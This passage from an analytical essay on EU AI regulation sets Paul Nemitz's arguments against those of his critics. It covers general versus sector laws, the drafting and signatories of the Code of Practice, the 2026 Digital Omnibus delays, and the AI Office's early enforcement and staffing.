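This is a problem for Nemitz's test, since lawmakers have to decide which experts to believe. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI development, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Nemitz might count some of this as foresight, while Mazzini considers the mood that year alarmist.

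Critics reply that early rules often misfire. Mazzini's example is a ban that Parliament added to the Act, on software that reads students' emotions. He told Spence that such software could help teachers engage students and personalise lessons, and that the GDPR already restricted profiling. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wanted to suspend the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. Silicon Continent quotes his view that authorities should judge models on their "real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks".

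Mazzini's example is a good one, but it concerns a use of AI, so it does not support the view that rules on uses are safer than rules on models. What a rule requires matters more than whether it applies to uses or models. A ban on classroom software prevents both its harms and its benefits, so nobody in the EU can find out which would have been larger. A duty to test models and report incidents costs money but produces the kind of evidence that Draghi wants. Lawmakers need less proof to justify that duty than a ban.

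The three governments would also have collected evidence during their observation period. But they would have looked for breaches of the transparency rules, and a developer could publish an accurate model card for a dangerous model.

### General laws and sector laws

Nemitz prefers openly worded general laws to separate ones for each sector. He told MOSTLY AI in 2022 that the best laws last a long time, and gave constitutions as an example. People can reinterpret their open wording as circumstances change, whereas phone software needs an update every few weeks because a computer cannot think for itself. He wanted lawmakers to define general rules first and add special ones where a sector needed them. He argued that separate sector laws leave gaps and become so complex that only rich companies can manage them.

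Mazzini has come to the opposite conclusion. He told Spence that he would now start sector by sector, with a few clear high-risk uses, and extend the system gradually.

The Act contains both rules that apply everywhere and rules for listed uses, so its history is a partial test of the two approaches. Nemitz's example of a rule that should apply everywhere was the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. This duty was in the 2021 proposal and stayed in the final Act because it does not depend on how a chatbot works. The list of high-risk uses did less well. It covered recruitment tools, including those built on language models, but lawmakers had to write a new chapter for ChatGPT.

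Nemitz can fairly say that the part of the Act that failed was a list of sectors. More open wording, such as a general duty to "make AI safe", would have covered model developers from the start, but they would not have known what to test or when they had done enough. The lawmakers chose precise wording instead, including a threshold of 10^25 calculations, which is far from the broad language of a constitution.

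Lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated, so they allowed the Commission to change it. Parliament and the Council can object to a change but do not have to vote for it. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) welcome the move towards acting before harm occurs but see open questions about democratic legitimacy. The Commission's power to change the threshold raises such a question for Nemitz, since he holds that parliament itself must decide whatever is essential, and the threshold largely determines which companies have the strictest duties.

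Mazzini's approach has a different weakness. A law on hiring could regulate the recruitment tool well, perhaps at less cost to small companies. But the language model behind the tool may also be part of a medical device and a tutoring program. Under separate sector laws, the model's developer could face three sets of demands for the same documentation, or none.

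## Enforcement after adoption: the Code of Practice and the 2026 amendments

Nemitz prefers law to self-regulation because authorities can enforce law, so his argument depends on what companies and regulators do once a law is in force. In his Lotico talk of February 2023, he described what he expects of companies.

### Compliance and litigation

Nemitz wanted companies to stay in "the good center of legality", choosing clearly legal practices over the most aggressive ones their lawyers think they can defend. He called it "rotten" to believe that disruptive innovation includes disrupting the law. He thought lawyers share the responsibility because they can steer a client towards or away from conflict.

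He complained mainly that the largest technology companies regularly appeal regulators' decisions all the way to the highest court, which he thought they did to intimidate regulators. He estimated that a single case can occupy at least 20 of a regulator's staff for at least five years. A regulator that expects this may start discussing every decision with the company first, and end up making only decisions the company accepts.

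Five years is realistic. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and Google lost its last appeal in 2024. But companies sometimes win. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, the EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024. If Intel had accepted the decision to spare the regulator litigation, it would have paid a fine that the Commission could not justify in court.

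As a former trial lawyer for the Commission, Nemitz knows how burdensome such cases are for a regulator. He is less convincing on when a company may fairly appeal. The AI Act, for example, requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, and companies cannot be sure of staying well within that rule until someone has established its limits.

### How the Code of Practice works

The EU's lawmakers hoped to settle many such questions outside court, through a Code of Practice. The Act states the duties of model developers briefly, and the Code describes practical steps for meeting them. Under Article 53, developers may rely on the Code to show that they comply until the EU has a formal technical standard. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow an approved code must still meet its duties under the Act and show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which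 the Commission assesses.

The Code of Practice is a kind of voluntary code that Nemitz can accept, because it supplements a law. In 2025 he was concerned that the companies were using the Code to weaken that law.

### The June 2025 article

The drafting began in September 2024, with 13 scientists in charge and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. The Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 passed without a final text. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving in to a few American companies. Amin Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit organisation. Their argument had three steps:

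- The Commission had held separate meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest draft.
- Some people in the EU had begun to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it. Companies could therefore demand a weaker text by threatening not to sign.
- The Commission did not need their signatures. The Act binds every company that wants to sell in the EU, and the Commission could approve the Code without them.

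They also gave examples of companies that "complain, then comply". Google first said it could not handle requests to remove search results about individuals, but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers have repeatedly called new emission limits impossible and then met them. These examples are a good reason to discount early protests, though they do not show that every new rule is workable or cheap.

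Luca Bertuzzi, who covers AI policy for the news service MLex, independently supported their point about signatures two weeks later, when he spoke to Jahangir (2025) for *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*. He said the Commission was under pressure to show that the Act did not hold back innovation, and that signatures were the best way to show it. The Commission had offered developers a grace period in private meetings, and admitted this only after the press revealed it.

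The Commission had a reasonable case for working closely with the developers. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite them to help draw up the Code, while civil society and other groups "may support the process". As Bertuzzi pointed out, under the Act, the Code was always meant to be developed with the model providers. But this doesn't explain why a few of them should see a draft that the other participants could not.

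Nemitz and Oueslati also cited Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, who had said that Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. But a few days after the article appeared, Mistral was among the European companies that publicly asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act.

### The final Code and its signatories

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is for developers of models with systemic risk.

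A group of European Parliament members complained that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed some public transparency and weakened the rules on assessing and reducing risks. This is close to what Nemitz and Oueslati had feared. However, Bertuzzi found nobody who was really happy with the result, and the developers seemed the unhappiest. The American companies evidently did not get everything they wanted, but their lobbying may still have weakened the text.

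The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, as it had announced in February. It said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Bertuzzi had warned about this kind of partial signing because a chapter, such as the one on copyright, would be meaningless if every large developer left it out. Only one did, so the damage was small.

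### What happens to a company that refuses

Nemitz and Oueslati made several legal claims about such companies, which the text of the Act supports only in part. (The articles below are as they stood when the two men wrote.)

They said that if the large companies rejected the Code, or the Commission did not give it general validity, the Commission "will have to" propose alternative rules. Under Article 56, the Commission "may" do so, but only if the Code is not finished by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office finds it inadequate, regardless of how many companies sign. That condition was not met, because the Code was ready in July and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed on 1 August that it was adequate.

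They were right that the Commission could approve the Code without the companies, but their suggestion that it might adopt "a more rigorous version" is doubtful, because Article 56 provides for approving a code, not rewriting one. The Commission can give a code "general validity" across the EU, but representatives of the member states vote on this and can block it.

Approval would also change less for a company like Meta than Nemitz and Oueslati implied. They wrote that companies that had not signed would be "compelled to comply in any case". This is true of the Act's duties, but not of the Code's specific measures. If one of those measures is testing by outside experts, for example, Meta could still argue after approval that its own arrangement works equally well, and the Commission would have to assess that argument. Nemitz and Oueslati describe this option earlier in the article, and rightly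 add that it takes a lot of work.

The Commission also cannot fine a company for refusing to sign. Article 101 allows fines for breaking the Act's rules on models, withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order to correct something. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider any commitments the company made under a code, so signing may reduce a later fine.

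The same article contains a version of the penalty for lying that Nemitz suggested in 2022. The Commission can fine a developer for giving it misleading information, though not for misleading a parliament. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Would American courts use the Code?

The article's boldest prediction concerns the United States. Nemitz and Oueslati expected the Code to become a global "standard of care", the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company. A developer that ignored it could then be found negligent. They wrote that American judges would eventually use punitive damages to punish the "we don't care" attitude of those who refused to sign.

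The part about negligence is plausible. American courts accept industry practice and published safety standards as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what a reasonable company would do. If most large developers test their models as the Code describes, a victim's lawyer can cite that practice against a developer that did not.

But refusing to sign the Code is not negligent in itself. A company that rejects it but takes equally good precautions has been careful enough. A victim must also prove that a missing precaution caused the harm, and a judge may give little weight to a European document or keep it from the jury. Punitive damages usually require much worse conduct than carelessness. In California, for instance, the victim must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

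California's own suit against OpenAI could become an early test. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged in November 2026 that the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court deciding which safeguards were adequate could look at the Code, and also at California's 2025 law on advanced models, which is a more obvious benchmark for an American judge.

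Even if the Code plays a part, the case would not quite confirm the prediction, because OpenAI signed the Code. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI broke its own commitments, which is easier than arguing that a company should have followed a code it had rejected.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the Act in July 2026. These were its main effects on the timetable:

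| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A test programme for new AI ("sandbox") in every member state | August 2026 | August 2027 |
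| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The law also softened a duty that already applied. The Council of the EU's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026) explains that companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but must take measures to promote that knowledge.

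The relevant delay for general-purpose models comes from the original Act, which gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into line. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus left the size of the fines unchanged. The computing threshold for systemic risk also stayed at 10^25 operations, although one group quoted by Euronews had called it outdated and wanted the Omnibus to raise it.

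### Did the delay have an empirical basis?

Nemitz talked to Hendrix in May 2026, as news broke of the agreement to delay parts of the Act. He said that the proposals to loosen the EU's digital rules had little empirical basis and catered to "a feeling of overregulation", and that some senior Commission officials had said the same. He blamed American companies and Trump's movement for encouraging this feeling, but also a European habit of complaining among businesspeople. He had learned in his first semester as a law student in Hamburg that "whining is the greeting of the businessmen".

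This is too sweeping as a description of the delay to the high-risk rules. The official reasons are that the technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities, and both are observable facts. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for supervision was by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

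Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser, thinks the member states' delays matter more than the missing standards. She points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that companies can prove compliance without standards, whereas the law cannot work without authorities to enforce it.

Nemitz has a stronger case when he disputes the claim that the Act costs too much. The European Commission based its proposal on a public consultation, a call for evidence, a "reality check" with companies and a panel of small businesses. These are good ways to find out what companies think of a law, but they do not measure what it costs or what protection people lose when it is delayed. The Commission also did not carry out a full impact assessment.

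AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* comes close to Nemitz's view. The Berlin campaign group says the Omnibus "should not have happened" and that the Commission should have supported the Act with guidance, resources and faster work on standards. That might have been the better policy in 2024. But by 2026, many countries had no working authority to apply the strict rules that would have covered recruitment software without a delay.

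Nemitz also feared that the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, would pass the deregulation proposals with the far right. "People get the policy they voted for," he said of the new Parliament. He noted that a conservative commissioner, Viviane Reding, had championed the GDPR, and hoped that the EPP would stay with the Social Democrats, Greens and liberals.

Nemitz's fear did not come true on this law. Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The EPP and all the groups to its right have only about 380 seats, so the majority also needed votes from groups to the EPP's left. The text put to the final vote in June was a compromise from two committees, one chaired by a Green and the other by an EPP member. Parliament adopted none of the 14 amendments from two groups to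 the right of the EPP. His fear may still prove right about other parts of the digital package, such as changes to the GDPR.

### Critics who wanted more change

Some critics of the Act think the Omnibus did too little. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". She supports the new ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images, because it fixes a specific problem. But in her view the high-risk rules are badly designed, and delaying them does not help. The planned standards have to work for hospitals, schools and the police alike, and too few bodies are qualified to check products against several EU laws at once.

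She is probably too hard on the delay. Bertuzzi said in 2025 that a good technical standard can take four years and that the Act had allowed two. The new date gives the people writing the standards another 16 months. He also warned that negotiators may need a deadline to agree at all, in which case they could be just as far apart in 2027.

Raposo's best argument is that uncertain rules favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time" to deal with them. This should appeal to Nemitz, who said much the same about separate laws for each sector. If Raposo is right, a clearer Act could weaken the large companies' advantage, so not every simplification benefits them.

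Nick Clegg, Meta's former head of global affairs, calls the Act "a dog's dinner". He told Constantin (2026), in *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*, that lawmakers had bolted generative AI onto the Act, which is also Mazzini's complaint. But he said that voluntary rules were "not going to work", and wanted basic standards of transparency, testing and accountability for every company. Clegg left Meta in early 2025, shortly before it announced that it would not sign the Code. He now agrees with Nemitz that common rules are needed, though he dislikes the law that Nemitz defends.

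### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. The commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv, for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

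This was a quick start, but several politicians wanted more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German EPP member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

That incident also exposed a possible gap in the law. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times called this a murky area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Yet Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may arise from a model's "development" as well as its use. The Commission could argue that OpenAI's duties for models already on the market cover some of its internal testing, and OpenAI could argue that the exemption takes precedence, the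 kind of dispute that companies take to the highest court.

Staffing is the most practical problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and about 40 in September, according to the New York Times. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions. But the Office has filled the post of lead scientific adviser, which was still vacant in mid-2025, and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts.

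Meanwhile, the AI Office's workload has grown. It now also enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for AI products whose maker developed the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). ChatGPT also falls under the Digital Services Act because the Commission has designated it a very large search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher whose analysis Uuk also summarises, wants the teams enforcing the two laws to connect their risk assessments. Nemitz asked for something similar in 2023, when he said Europe needed a "great book of coherence" to explain how its digital laws fit together.

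His estimate of the staff a regulator needs for litigation now looks especially relevant. If one contested fine occupies 20 people for five years, that is half as many people as work in the AI safety unit. Many of them would be lawyers from elsewhere in the Commission, but they would still need the unit's engineers to explain what the model did.
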